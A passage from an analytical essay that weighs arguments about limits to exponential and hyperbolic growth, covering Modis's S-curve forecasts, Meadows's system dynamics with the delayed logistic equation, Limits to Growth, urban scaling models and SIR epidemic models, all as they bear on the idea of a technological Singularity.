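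A more basic problem with nesting is that it cannot show which S-curve is the last, or when the chain would end, without independent knowledge of the outer ceiling. Chemical elements and Italian railways have a visible outer limit, because the number of stable elements and the area of Italy are both finite. Computing has no comparable limit in sight, apart from the distant ones set by physics. Modis himself suggests that another S-curve could follow the population curve of the twentieth century, and cites the physicist Cesare Marchetti's calculation that Earth could support about a trillion people.

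The publisher printed replies from Kurzweil and Vinge alongside Modis's chapter. Kurzweil complained that he had made the same point about S-curves in his own book, and that most of Modis's examples were irrelevant because car accidents, AIDS, population, nuclear power and economic output are not information technologies. The number of internet users also has a ceiling, since it is limited by the number of people. Kurzweil cares about calculations per second per dollar, whose growth he said had not slowed. He thought physics allowed a further improvement of several trillion times, about as much as computing had already achieved.

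Kurzweil also pointed out that better software can add to the gains from hardware. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about a minute in 2003. In that time, processors became about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times faster.

Most of this reply is fair, though Kurzweil's own book included graphs of American output and internet growth. Modis does make one argument directly about computing power. He expects it to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10^50 calculations per second that Kurzweil foresaw, mainly because people will stop wanting more, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. That would still allow up to 10^25 calculations per second, about a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

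Vinge asked what level of computing and software is needed to produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would reach it. This seems the right way to judge any forecast of a ceiling, because a ceiling below that level would prevent Vinge's Singularity, while a higher one would only limit progress after it.

### The forecasts and what happened

The second argument, that important trends were already slowing, is easier to test, because Modis attached numbers and dates to it.

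Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to inflation-adjusted American output, and the logistic fitted about three times better by a standard measure of error. The logistic curve put the inflection point at about 2013, after which the economy should have added less each year. Instead it added more, averaging about $500 billion a year between 2013 and 2024, in 2017 dollars, compared with about $400 billion a year in the 1990s, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Modis was right that output no longer grows at its old percentage rate, which averaged more than 3% a year in the second half of the twentieth century and has been about 2.5% since 2013. But the percentage rate can fall without output approaching a ceiling, and it was even lower between 2000 and 2013.

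Modis expected growth in transistor counts to stop by the late 2020s at no more than eight times the 2012 level. His latest example, Intel's Poulson processor, had 3.1 billion transistors, which puts the ceiling at about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a single piece of silicon released in 2023, is well past that limit with 92 billion. That is nearly 30 times as many as Poulson had, or a doubling about every 27 months. The two chips are not strictly comparable, because the M3 Max includes a large graphics processor and Modis was counting Intel processors, for which Intel has mostly stopped publishing totals. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, but it consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, and it is debatable whether that counts as one chip.

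His worst forecast was about the internet. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom over and expected significant growth outside the United States and Europe to take a couple of decades. The 2012 chapter repeated the claim with new percentages and added ceilings. The last column below uses estimates for 2025.

| Share of people online | 2005 article | 2012 chapter | Forecast ceiling | 2025 |
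| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 68% | 72% | 72% | about 94% (all high-income countries) |
| Europe (EU in the 2012 chapter) | 45% | 67% | little above 67% | about 90% |
| Rest of the world | 8% | 18% | 33% within ten years | about 70% |

The figures for richer countries come from Voronoi (2025), a data site that summarizes statistics from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The world total of 6 billion comes from the ITU's own announcement, *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025). Even if all of the roughly 800 million people in the United States and the EU were online, at least 5.2 billion of the other 7.4 billion, or 70%, would have to be online too. The forecast looks reasonable only in the poorest regions, such as Africa, where 36% of people use the internet.

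Modis did allow for a second wave of growth after a decade-long lull, but there was no such lull. The choice of an S-curve wasn't at fault, since two forecasters can use the same type of curve and still disagree about whether growth is nearly over. In Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014), a technology analyst also fitted a logistic to the share of the world online, which was then 35%, but his curve put saturation no earlier than 2030. Growth may be slowing now. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026) gives 73.9% of the world online at the start of October 2026, with only 0.9% more users than a year earlier, though late reporting by some countries probably makes the increase look too small.

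Modis did much better on population. His logistic curve, fitted to data from 1900 to 2009, showed growth slowing, as it has. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) expects 9.0 billion people in 2040, close to the United States Census Bureau's forecast of 9.17 billion, although this agreement doesn't show that either forecast is right. Modis also expects the population to be nearly stable by then, whereas the United Nations expects it to keep growing to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

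### Whether societies restrain runaway trends

Modis's third argument is that societies keep dangerous trends in check without anyone planning it. In the United States, deaths in car accidents grew exponentially until the mid-1920s. They then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years, despite major changes in cars, roads and laws. Modis infers that society tolerates a certain level of deaths and reacts when deaths rise above it. On this view, Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s was a response to a temporary peak, and someone else would have led it if he hadn't.

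The death rate fell after 1980, to about 12 per 100,000 in 2023. Modis attributes the fall to people flying instead of driving, but that doesn't explain it, because Americans drove about twice as many miles in 2023 as in 1980, according to federal statistics. If society ever maintained a level of 24 per 100,000, seat belts and safer cars lowered it.

He successfully forecast the course of AIDS deaths in the United States. In the late 1980s, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, he fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the figures for the following years closely matched it until effective drugs reduced the share after 1995. He attributes the ceiling to "subconscious collective concern", but deliberate changes in sexual behaviour or a shortage of uninfected people at high risk could produce the same curve.

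Nuclear power is his third example. In the 1970s its share of the world's energy rose much faster than the shares of coal, oil and gas once had. Modis thinks this rapid growth may have caused accidents, and that environmentalists were reacting to the speed rather than to nuclear energy itself. His energy curves from the 1980s showed natural gas replacing oil while coal steadily declined, but coal held its share at the expense of gas. Modis treats the widening gap between forecast and reality as a pressure on the system that will emerge through environmental protest. His theory is hard to disprove if any departure from a curve counts as pressure to return to it.

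The examples show that harm can set off a balancing loop, whether or not anyone intends it. But in these examples people could see and count the harm while the trend was still growing, and Modis doesn't show that they would have the same warning in an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the pace of change has peaked

All three arguments rest on a broader forecast that the pace of change itself would soon start to fall. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 turning points from thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists by a museum, an encyclopedia and a Nobel prizewinner. He grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. To measure the change each milestone brought, he defined its importance as that change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, a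 milestone followed by a gap half as long brought twice as much change.

He then fitted two curves to the change per milestone. One was the bell-shaped curve for the rate of logistic growth. It peaked around 1990, so he expected milestones to become less frequent after that, with the next in 2038. He later moved that date to 2033 by counting from the last milestone, in 1995, instead of from 2000. The other curve, which he called an exponential, had gaps of 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3 years and so on, so all future milestones would arrive in less than 26 years.

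The second curve is exponential only when plotted against milestone number. It is a hyperbola when plotted against the calendar, because each gap between milestones is about 47% as long as the one before. Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* points out that this curve required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and none appeared. Their absence is good evidence against the hyperbola but not against ordinary exponential growth, and it doesn't refute Kurzweil's own date of 2045.

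The original data did not settle which curve is right. Modis reported confidence levels of 70% for the bell curve and 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance that random error would produce a fit at least that poor if the curve were correct, not the probability that the curve is correct, and 30% is well above the level at which the exponential would be rejected. Comparing the two fits directly favours the bell curve more strongly, but the curves separate only at the last few milestones, for which Modis had to assign error margins arbitrarily.

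In his 2025 paper, Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years before his forecast date. The dates below come from *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), which begins with the domestication of fire instead of the Big Bang.

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 |
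| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 27 to 29 (forecast) |

By Modis's own measure, the pace of change did not fall after 1990. The gap between milestones shrank from 46 years to 28, so the change per milestone rose by nearly two-thirds. Modis now places the peak at about the present, so it has moved forward with the observer, much as Kelly said the Singularity does.

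A critic could refuse to count AI as a milestone, and then the forecast for 2033 would still be open. The list depends heavily on such choices. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel prizewinners for the new version, but only a few scientists contributed, each with one or two suggestions. He took 25 milestones from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them. In 2012 he acknowledged the memory bias that Sandberg describes and wondered whether it explained the whole acceleration. He later answered that people are unlikely to forget the greatest events, and that the shape of his curve depends mainly on those since the Renaissance.

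Modis's recent papers add two reasons to expect a decline. One is an analogy with cream poured into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before the cream mixes and after it has mixed, but complex in between, when the cream forms swirls. Modis thinks society may be at the swirling stage, though he admits there is no direct way to measure its complexity. The analogy is loose, because the cup is a closed system, while society draws on a steady supply of outside energy.

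The other reason is population. Modis calculates that the annual increase in population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity. A newborn needs roughly that long to grow up and contribute ideas. This argument applies Kremer's link between people and inventions to a slowdown, and it gives a reason to expect less innovation as long as people still do the inventing.

Modis expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052 and suggests it will be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. An equally important milestone well before then would be strong evidence against his forecast. Confirming that the gaps between milestones are lengthening would take much longer, because he expects the gap after AI to be about as long as the one before it. The following gap, which he expects to last 35 to 40 years, would be the first clearly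 longer one, but nobody could recognize that before about 2080.

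## Why system dynamics treats unchecked growth as a danger

Modis expects growth to bend smoothly towards its ceiling. People who study systems agree that something will stop growth, but they don't assume it will stop smoothly. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the blog version of *Resisting Reduction*, Ito says he thinks most people other than the excited believers and the worried systems people believe in S-curves and expect nature to regulate itself, so that even a pandemic runs its course.

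### Ito's manifesto

Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab when he wrote the essay, begins by contrasting ecosystems with economies. Plants turn carbon dioxide, water and sunlight into glucose and oxygen, and other organisms live on both. Each substance is useful only to certain processes, so nothing in nature works like money, which buys nearly everything. Ito thinks this is why companies pile up money and power at society's expense, and he compares them to cancers. Healthy cells respond to their surroundings and even kill themselves if they stray into the wrong organ, whereas cancer cells keep multiplying regardless of what the body needs.

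Ito takes his warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Wiener feared organizations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods", and he called corporations machines of flesh and blood. Ito sees the giants of Silicon Valley as the latest such machines and belief in the Singularity as their religion. Computers have made the believers rich, which strengthens their faith that computers can solve everything. Ito points out that this is itself a reinforcing loop with very little to check it.

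His alternative is "humility over control". He argues that problems such as climate change and obesity often result from tools people used to solve earlier problems, so greater power and control won't be enough to solve them. Designers are also part of the systems they try to change. He wants them to aim for systems that flourish, which he measures by health and resilience instead of size, and he prefers to think of humans and machines as one "extended intelligence".

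Ito supports only some of these claims with arguments. He is right that an S-curve begins much like an exponential, and the side effects of past solutions are a good reason to distrust anyone who thinks society is fully controllable. But he asserts that the Singularity is a flawed idea without estimating where the limit on computing might be or explaining what would impose it. He also calls artificial intelligence the asymptote of exponential growth in computing and explains in a footnote that he means a vertical line, but exponential growth has no vertical asymptote, unlike hyperbolic growth.

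Comparing companies to cancer illustrates the danger but proves little, because competitors, courts and bankruptcy can limit a company's growth. Meadows made the comparison more carefully in her essay *Leverage Points*, where she wrote that corporations share the goal of engulfing everything with cancers and every living population. She argued that this goal is harmful only when no higher-level balancing loop restrains it.

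*Against Reduction*, a collection of essays inspired by the manifesto, takes a milder view of simplification. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, simplifying helps people interpret complicated situations, but they need to know when to do it. Ito's appeal to S-curves is a drastic simplification. He also concedes that a pandemic could cause an extinction before its growth slows. The curve of total infections would flatten in that case too, so even if nature regulates itself, the result can be catastrophic, depending on how the limit takes effect.

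### How growth meets a limit

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, founded system dynamics in the 1950s, and Meadows trained under him. She wrote that a system with an unchecked reinforcing loop will eventually destroy itself, which is why such systems are rare. Usually a balancing loop takes over, but only sometimes because people act before the damage is complete. An epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect, or when people take stronger and stronger steps to avoid infection. Erosion on overgrazed land stops when it reaches bedrock, or when farmers reduce their herds and plant trees.

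Whether people can act in time depends on how long a system takes to respond. Meadows once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the taps, so she alternated between scalding and freezing. Electricity companies have the same problem on a larger scale. A power station takes several years to build and then lasts about thirty years, and almost every electricity industry has swung between too much capacity and too little, despite immense efforts at forecasting.

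Oscillation is tolerable if the ceiling stays fixed. But Meadows warned that when a system has a danger point, past which damage is irreversible, a long delay leads to overshoot and collapse. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska, where they had no predators and the ground was thick with lichen. The biologist David Klein counted about 6,000 in 1963. Three years later, after a severe winter, he found 42. The herd had eaten most of the lichen, which takes decades to regrow, so the island could no longer support nearly as many reindeer.

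### The effect of delay in numbers

A small change to the logistic equation shows how delay produces overshoot:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x(t − T)/K)

The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed this version in 1948. T is the delay, and x(t − T) is the size of the stock a time T ago. The balancing loop responds to this earlier size, so growth stops only when x(t − T) reaches the ceiling. The stock therefore keeps growing for a time T after it passes the ceiling.

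The outcome depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay, rT. To see why, let u be the fraction by which the stock exceeds the ceiling. When u is small, the equation simplifies to

du/dt = −ru(t − T)

If u changes as e^(λt), then λ must satisfy λ = −re^(−λT). The stock approaches the ceiling smoothly only if this equation has a real solution, which requires rT to be at most 1/e (about 0.37). Above that, λ is complex and the stock swings around the ceiling. The swings die away as long as rT is below π/2 (about 1.57). At exactly π/2 they stay the same size, and each cycle lasts four times the delay T, so the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Above π/2 the swings grow until they settle into a permanent cycle.

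The table applies the full equation to a stock that starts far below its ceiling and doubles every year while it is small (r = 0.69). Only the delay differs between rows.

| Delay | rT | First peak | Next low point | Later behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.35 | none | none | rises smoothly to the ceiling |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 7% above the ceiling | about 1% below it | settles at the ceiling |
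| 3 years | 2.08 | 3.2 times the ceiling | 4% of the ceiling | repeats every 13 to 14 years |

Most observers would probably overlook the overshoot with a delay of one year, but with a delay of three years, the stock loses nearly 99% of its peak size in each crash. All three stocks have the same growth rate and ceiling, and they look identical while they are small. Even someone who knows that growth will stop therefore can't tell from the early curve which of them will crash.

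This equation is too optimistic because it keeps the ceiling fixed. Unlike the reindeer, the stock with the three-year delay always recovers. If time spent above the ceiling permanently lowers it, the second peak is smaller than the first or never comes.

Delay is more dangerous under hyperbolic growth because the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If a balancing loop with a delay of one period acts on the hyperbolic stock from the earlier table of three curves, the product of rate and delay passes 0.37 at about time 7.3 and 1.57 at about time 9.4. These thresholds are exact only for a constant r, but a loop that responds quickly enough for most of the run still becomes too slow near the end.

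A believer in the Singularity could reply that the delay may shrink too. If faster machines also speed up the monitoring of harm and the response to it, rT might stay roughly constant however large r becomes. This would hold for delays that consist of thinking or calculation, but it seems less plausible for elections, court cases, or the time a forest takes to grow back.

### Why Meadows would slow the growth first

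*Leverage Points* ranks twelve places to intervene in a system by effectiveness. Meadows began the list on a flip chart during a meeting about new world trade rules, which she thought promoted growth above all else with only weak controls. Constants such as taxes and standards rank last, the length of delays ninth, the strength of balancing loops eighth, and the strength of reinforcing loops seventh.

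Donella Meadows usually prefers weakening a reinforcing loop to strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it. Slower growth gives every balancing loop more time to work, including loops that nobody has identified. She compares this to slowing a car that is going too fast instead of calling for more responsive brakes. Delays are often impossible to shorten, since a child or a forest can't be made to mature faster. In the delayed logistic equation, halving the growth rate r has the same effect on stability as halving the delay T, and r is usually easier to change. Some proposals to slow AI development rest on similar reasoning.

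The delayed equation gives another reason, which Meadows doesn't mention. Suppose the growth rate reacted twice as sharply to any excess over the ceiling, but still a year late. Near the ceiling, the stock would behave as if rT had doubled from 0.69 to 1.39, close to the point where the swings never die away. A stronger correction that arrives late makes the overshoot worse, just as turning the tap further on a slow shower makes the temperature swing more.

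Meadows called her ranking of interventions tentative and "slithery", and said that every item had exceptions. The ranking is also based only on how much each intervention changes a system's behaviour, which leaves out what people lose by waiting. If Kurzweil is right that faster research would end disease, more people would die if it were slowed, and those deaths would have to be weighed against the gain in stability.

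She also described what happens in Forrester's world model when the growth rate of capital keeps rising. The economy goes from exponential growth to oscillation, then to oscillation with a double beat, and then to chaos, in which its movements are bounded but unpredictable. Meadows wasn't worried about this, because it occurs only at unrealistic rates, equivalent to an economy that doubles within a year. But many believers in the Singularity expect growth at least that fast. Hanson's next growth era, for example, would double world output in about two weeks. Forrester's model can't describe such an economy reliably, since it assumes that factories take years to build, but believers can't dismiss the possibility of instability, as Meadows did, by calling such growth rates unrealistic.

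### The Limits to Growth

Forrester built the world model for the Club of Rome, an international group that wanted to know how poverty, pollution and resource depletion were connected. He concluded that growth was the place to intervene, and that the world's leaders were pushing it in the wrong direction. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens then built a more detailed model, World3, and published its results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*.

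In World3, population and industrial capital each grow through a reinforcing loop. Food supply, pollution and a finite stock of non-renewable resources limit that growth, often after long delays. The book's standard run assumes the world goes on much as before. As the best deposits run out, industry has to put more and more of its capital into extracting what remains, until it has too little capital left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls in the early twenty-first century, and population follows some decades later. With twice the resources, growth lasts longer, but pollution then ends it. The runs that avoid collapse combine better technology with deliberate limits on population and capital.

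Economists attacked both models. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), William Nordhaus complained that Forrester's version left no proper room for technical progress or for replacing one resource with another. Robert Solow objected that the models had no price system. As a resource becomes scarce, its price should rise, so buyers use less and firms look for substitutes long before it runs out. A group at the University of Sussex reworked World3 and found that steady annual improvements in recycling, pollution control and resource discovery could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

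These critics argued that the models omitted or underestimated balancing loops, and that a ceiling can rise. If technology raises the ceiling, K, as fast as the stock grows, the stock never gets closer to it. The 1972 book allowed demand to grow exponentially but gave technology only limited improvements, so its conclusion followed partly from that choice.

Meadows argued that prices and technology do respond, but late, because the world's factories and boilers can change only so fast, even when prices and ideas change quickly. Slowing growth was therefore more effective in the world model than faster innovation or freer markets. She added that some prices make scarcity worse. When fish become scarce, their price rises, which makes it more profitable to catch the few that are left.

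Her fish are a good counterexample to Solow, but only because nobody owns the stock. The owner of a copper mine has a reason to save some copper until the price rises, whereas any fish that a boat's captain leaves can be caught by other boats. The price argument is therefore strongest for minerals and fuels, whose depletion causes the collapse in the standard run, and weakest for pollution, which causes the collapse when resources are twice as plentiful.

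Several researchers have since compared World3 with the historical record. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 and again in 2014 that the data followed the standard run fairly closely. In 2021 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios. The two closest were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, in which output declines more gently. In both, growth stops within a decade or two of her study. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model's parameters to recent data in 2023 and still obtained overshoot and collapse, though the peaks were somewhat higher and came a few years later.

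This is better than most fifty-year-old models could do, but it is weak evidence for a collapse. The scenarios rise together for decades and separate only around the present, so a good fit to past data mainly supports the modelled rise. The standard run already has industrial output per person falling from about 2015, but actual output per person has continued to grow. The scenarios with doubled resources or rapid technical progress remain possible, and the next ten or twenty years of data should distinguish them much better than all the data so far.

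### Cities that need ever faster innovation

*The Limits to Growth* has finite resources as its ceiling. A model of cities reaches a similar warning without specifying any ceiling at all. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, a team that included the physicist Geoffrey West, studied how the properties of cities change with size. Many follow a power law:

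Y = Y₀N^β

Here N is a city's population and Y is some total, such as wages, patents or crimes. For roads and electric cables, β is below 1, so larger cities need less of them per person. For social activity, β is around 1.2, so people in larger cities earn more, invent more and commit more crimes. At that value, doubling a city's population multiplies these totals by about 2.3.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give the growth equation that the team derived from this law:

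dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

A city of N people produces Y₀N^β resources. It uses R to maintain each person and puts the surplus into adding inhabitants, each of whom requires E. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually takes all the output and the population levels off, which is why animals stop growing. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its upkeep, output exceeds upkeep by a growing margin and the population reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Moravec's rule.

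No city can do that, so one that stays on this course runs out of resources and collapses or shrinks. The 2007 team's way out is a major innovation, which changes the numbers in the equation and starts the city on a new curve. But the new curve has its own singularity, and the city now starts from a larger population. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, give a formula for the time remaining. If upkeep is small enough to ignore and E is set to 1, it is approximately

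1 / ((β − 1)Y₀N₀^(β−1))

where N₀ is the starting population. With β at 1.2 and Y₀ unchanged, a city that starts ten times larger has 63% as long before its singularity, and one that starts a thousand times larger has a quarter as long. Each innovation therefore has to arrive sooner than the one before. Kurzweil describes much the same sequence of new technologies as the reason growth can continue. In the city model it is a series of deadlines.

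Wong and Bartlett extend the model to the whole world, which they think the internet is turning into one global city. They expect "asymptotic burnout", when the deadlines come faster than people can innovate, and they argue that missing even one would probably set civilization back. A civilization that sees this coming could give up endless growth and aim for stability. They suggest this might be why nobody has detected extraterrestrials, since any civilization out there has either burnt out or stopped expanding.

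According to Wong and Bartlett, a civilization with β between 1 and 2 could in theory continue forever, because the shrinking intervals between innovations still add up to an infinite total. Above 2 the total is finite, and they speculate that exchanges between artificial agents might push β that high. The threshold of 2 is correct if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle doubles the population instead and β is 1.2, each interval is 87% as long as the last, and all the intervals together last less than eight times as long as the first. The civilization would then need infinitely many innovations in a finite time, even at the current β of cities.

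A weakness of the model is that it applies β to a single city as it grows, although the power law came from comparing cities of different sizes at one date. Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, tested this with tax and population records for 73 Swedish labour markets between 1990 and 2012. When he compared the markets in 2012, a 1% larger labour force went with 0.039% higher average wages. When he followed each market over time, the figure was 0.82%, though most of that reflected national growth and better education. After he controlled for such changes, it was 0.094%, still more than twice the 2012 figure.

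*Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) found an even wider gap in 275 Chinese cities. For economic output, β averaged 1.14 across cities and 3.18 within a city over time, during years of very fast national growth. Built-up area rose more slowly than population from smaller to larger cities, but faster than population in most individual cities as they grew. Some cities switched from one pattern to the other after 2008.

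Output still rose faster than population over time in both studies, so neither rules out the singularity. But if β varies this much between cities and between decades, nobody can use it to calculate when it would happen. The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn replaced the power law with a model in which output grows as N log N. The population then follows a double exponential and never becomes infinite. They found that the two models are very hard to tell apart except close to the singularity. They still prefer the power law, because the logarithmic model implies that patents vanish in American towns of fewer than about 200 people and murders vanish in Brazilian towns of fewer than 14,454.

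The equation also assumes that a city uses its surplus to add people. World population stopped following a hyperbola when richer parents began to have fewer children, and a rich city can likewise spend its surplus on comfort instead of growth. The 2007 model is most worrying for a stock that puts its whole surplus into further growth.

### Whether slow layers absorb the shock

Stewart Brand, who co-founded the Long Now Foundation to encourage long-term thinking, also reasons about systems but is much less worried. In Long Now's *Pace Layers*, he divides civilization into six layers, from the fastest-changing to the slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Innovation happens in the fast layers, while the slow ones preserve what works and restrain the rest. He compares this to a conifer forest, where needles change within a year and the whole forest over a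 thousand years, so a bad season for needles hardly affects the forest.

Brand concludes that people needn't fear that a reinforcing loop "such as the Singularity" will crash the whole system. He thinks civilization can usually isolate and absorb such a disruption, and he sees no need to deplore governments for changing more slowly than technology, because they are supposed to change slowly. Long Now's *Elements of a Durable Civilization* (2024) repeats the argument and lists AI among supposed threats to civilization. Brand takes most of these threats seriously but thinks it is an exaggeration to say that any of them will certainly end civilization. He considers global civilization robust because it is complex. He writes that regional civilizations die all the time, but that civilization as a practice has continued without a gap since the first cities.

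Meadows says slow responses cause overshoot, while Brand says slowness keeps the system steady. They can both be right because they mean different kinds of slowness. A lake floods less often than a river because it holds so much water compared with what flows in. Meadows calls a large stock like this a buffer, and it absorbs shocks without anyone having to react. A regulator who needs five years to write a rule is slow to react, and a problem that doubles every year will be 32 times larger when the rule arrives. Brand's culture and nature are mostly buffers, whereas governance is often supposed to be the regulator.

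A buffer fails if a fast layer can drain it. Brand warns that forests, fisheries and aquifers will be lost if governance and culture let commerce push nature at a commercial pace. His claim about the Singularity therefore holds only if the slow layers continue to restrain the fast ones. The historical record he relies on is also less reassuring for a global civilization. Civilization survived the death of the Akkadian and Minoan empires because others existed elsewhere, but if a global civilization collapsed, there would be no others.

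The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, in *Pace Layers*, says that nobody can falsify or quantify the scheme, though he uses it. Without numbers, "usually" can't be turned into a probability, and a single failure to absorb a shock would not contradict it. Still, the layers suggest where to look for resistance. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) applies them to the construction of data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. According to this essay, a data centre would normally take decades from proposal to completion, but companies are now trying to finish in years. Governments, universities and other organizations can't adapt that fast, which is the essay's explanation for the strong emotions in the debate over where to build data centres.

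## Pandemics and the problem of seeing a limit in advance

Epidemics are a good test of Ito's remark about pandemics and of whether anyone can see a limit in advance. An epidemic is a simple reinforcing loop, health authorities count cases every day, and the number of people infected can't exceed the population. Technology forecasters usually have much less information.

Kastens and Shipley (2020), in *What do COVID-19, climate change, feuds and explosions have in common?*, list confirmed American deaths from COVID-19 at two-day intervals. The total was 47 on 14 March 2020, then 68, 108, 150 and 340, and it reached 10,989 after 24 days, doubling about every three days. *Epidemics* (2020) points out that when an epidemic doubles every three days, half of everyone ever infected caught the disease within the last three days. But the doubling time for American deaths was already lengthening,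 from 2.7 days in the first half of the series to 3.5 days in the second, and nobody could be sure what the change meant.

### The SIR model

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the standard model of an epidemic in 1927. It divides the population into three stocks: S, the share who are still susceptible, I, the share who are infected, and R, the share who have recovered or died. People move from S to I to R:

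dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The model multiplies it by S because contact with someone who is immune or already ill has no effect. The constant γ is the share of infected people who recover or die each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the number of people one infected person infects when the epidemic is just starting. (It has nothing to do with the stock R.)

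At the start S is almost 1, so the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − γ)I, which gives exponential growth if R0 is above 1. As people catch the disease, S falls, and each infected person infects only R0 × S others. The number of infected people stops growing when R0 × S equals 1. By then, a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease. If R0 is 2, that share is half, and new infections per day peak somewhat earlier, when 36% of the population has caught the disease.

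The epidemic doesn't stop at that point, because many people are still infectious. With an R0 of 2, about 15% of the population is infected at the turn. They go on to infect others, although fewer than one each. To find the final total, divide the first equation by the third:

dS/dR = −R0 × S

The solution is S = exp(−R0 × R), if nearly everyone was susceptible at the beginning. At the end nobody is infected, so everyone has either escaped or is in R. If z is the share who ever caught the disease, then

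z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

This equation has no neat solution, but a computer or a few rounds of trial and error will solve it.

| R0 | Share infected when the epidemic turns | Share infected in the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

With an R0 of 2, 30% of the population catches the disease after the number of people currently infected has peaked. If nobody ever recovered, the model would reduce to the logistic equation with the whole population as its ceiling. Recovery makes the S-curve slightly lopsided. Someone who used the logistic rule and doubled the total on the day new infections peaked would forecast that 73% of the population would eventually be infected instead of 80%, a small error compared with the ones that follow.

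### Shortage of people and change of behaviour

In the SIR model with a constant β, an epidemic can end only because too few susceptible people remain. But in the spring of 2020, Spain's epidemic began to shrink because people stayed at home, while the shortage of susceptible people was still too small to matter much. A national antibody survey found that about 5% of people in Spain had caught the virus. Most early estimates of R0 were between 2 and 3, which implied that the epidemic would keep growing until at least half the population had been infected.

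When behaviour causes the bend, the ceiling depends on what people choose to do and for how long. Suppose a disease has an R0 of 2, and restrictions reduce it to 1.2. The epidemic then ends after infecting 31% of the population, and a graph of total cases shows a complete S-curve. But 69% of people are still susceptible, so if life returns to normal, each infected person will infect 2 × 0.69, or about 1.4 others. A few remaining cases are enough to start a second wave, which takes the total to 65%. An S-curve fitted to the first wave would have matched the data very well but put the ceiling at less than half its real height.

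The total of 65% is lower than the 80% the disease would have reached without restrictions. Slowing an epidemic reduces the total number of infections as well as spreading them over a longer time. Many popular graphs in 2020 showed this incorrectly, as *Flatten the COVID-19 curve* explains.

### Whether a bend leads to a peak

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether Spain's early figures could have shown that its lockdown would work. They added a fourth stock to the SIR model, for susceptible people in confinement. People enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they ignore the rules. In the long run a share p/(p + q) of susceptible people remains in circulation. While few people have caught the disease, the reproduction number therefore falls gradually from R0 to

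R0 × p/(p + q)

If this is below 1, cases peak and decline. If it is above 1, growth slows to a lower exponential rate. The curve bends either way. Under the middle estimates for Spain, active cases would have gone from doubling in less than two days to doubling about once a month. For a while, that slowdown would have looked like an approaching peak.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March, about two weeks into the lockdown. It matched the past well, but it gave only a 26% chance that confinement would produce a peak. The 95% range of forecasts ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. Cases peaked around 18 April. But the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which changed the conditions of the forecast, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low.

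Forecasts were still imprecise after the peak. Using data up to 9 May, Castro and colleagues tried to estimate when active cases would fall below 1,000, and the plausible dates covered about three months. They also generated error-free artificial data from their own equations and still got a wide range of forecasts from the growing phase. Perfect data from a known equation would in principle determine the future exactly, but their fitting method allowed for errors even when there were none. The test therefore shows that a small error is enough to ruin a forecast.

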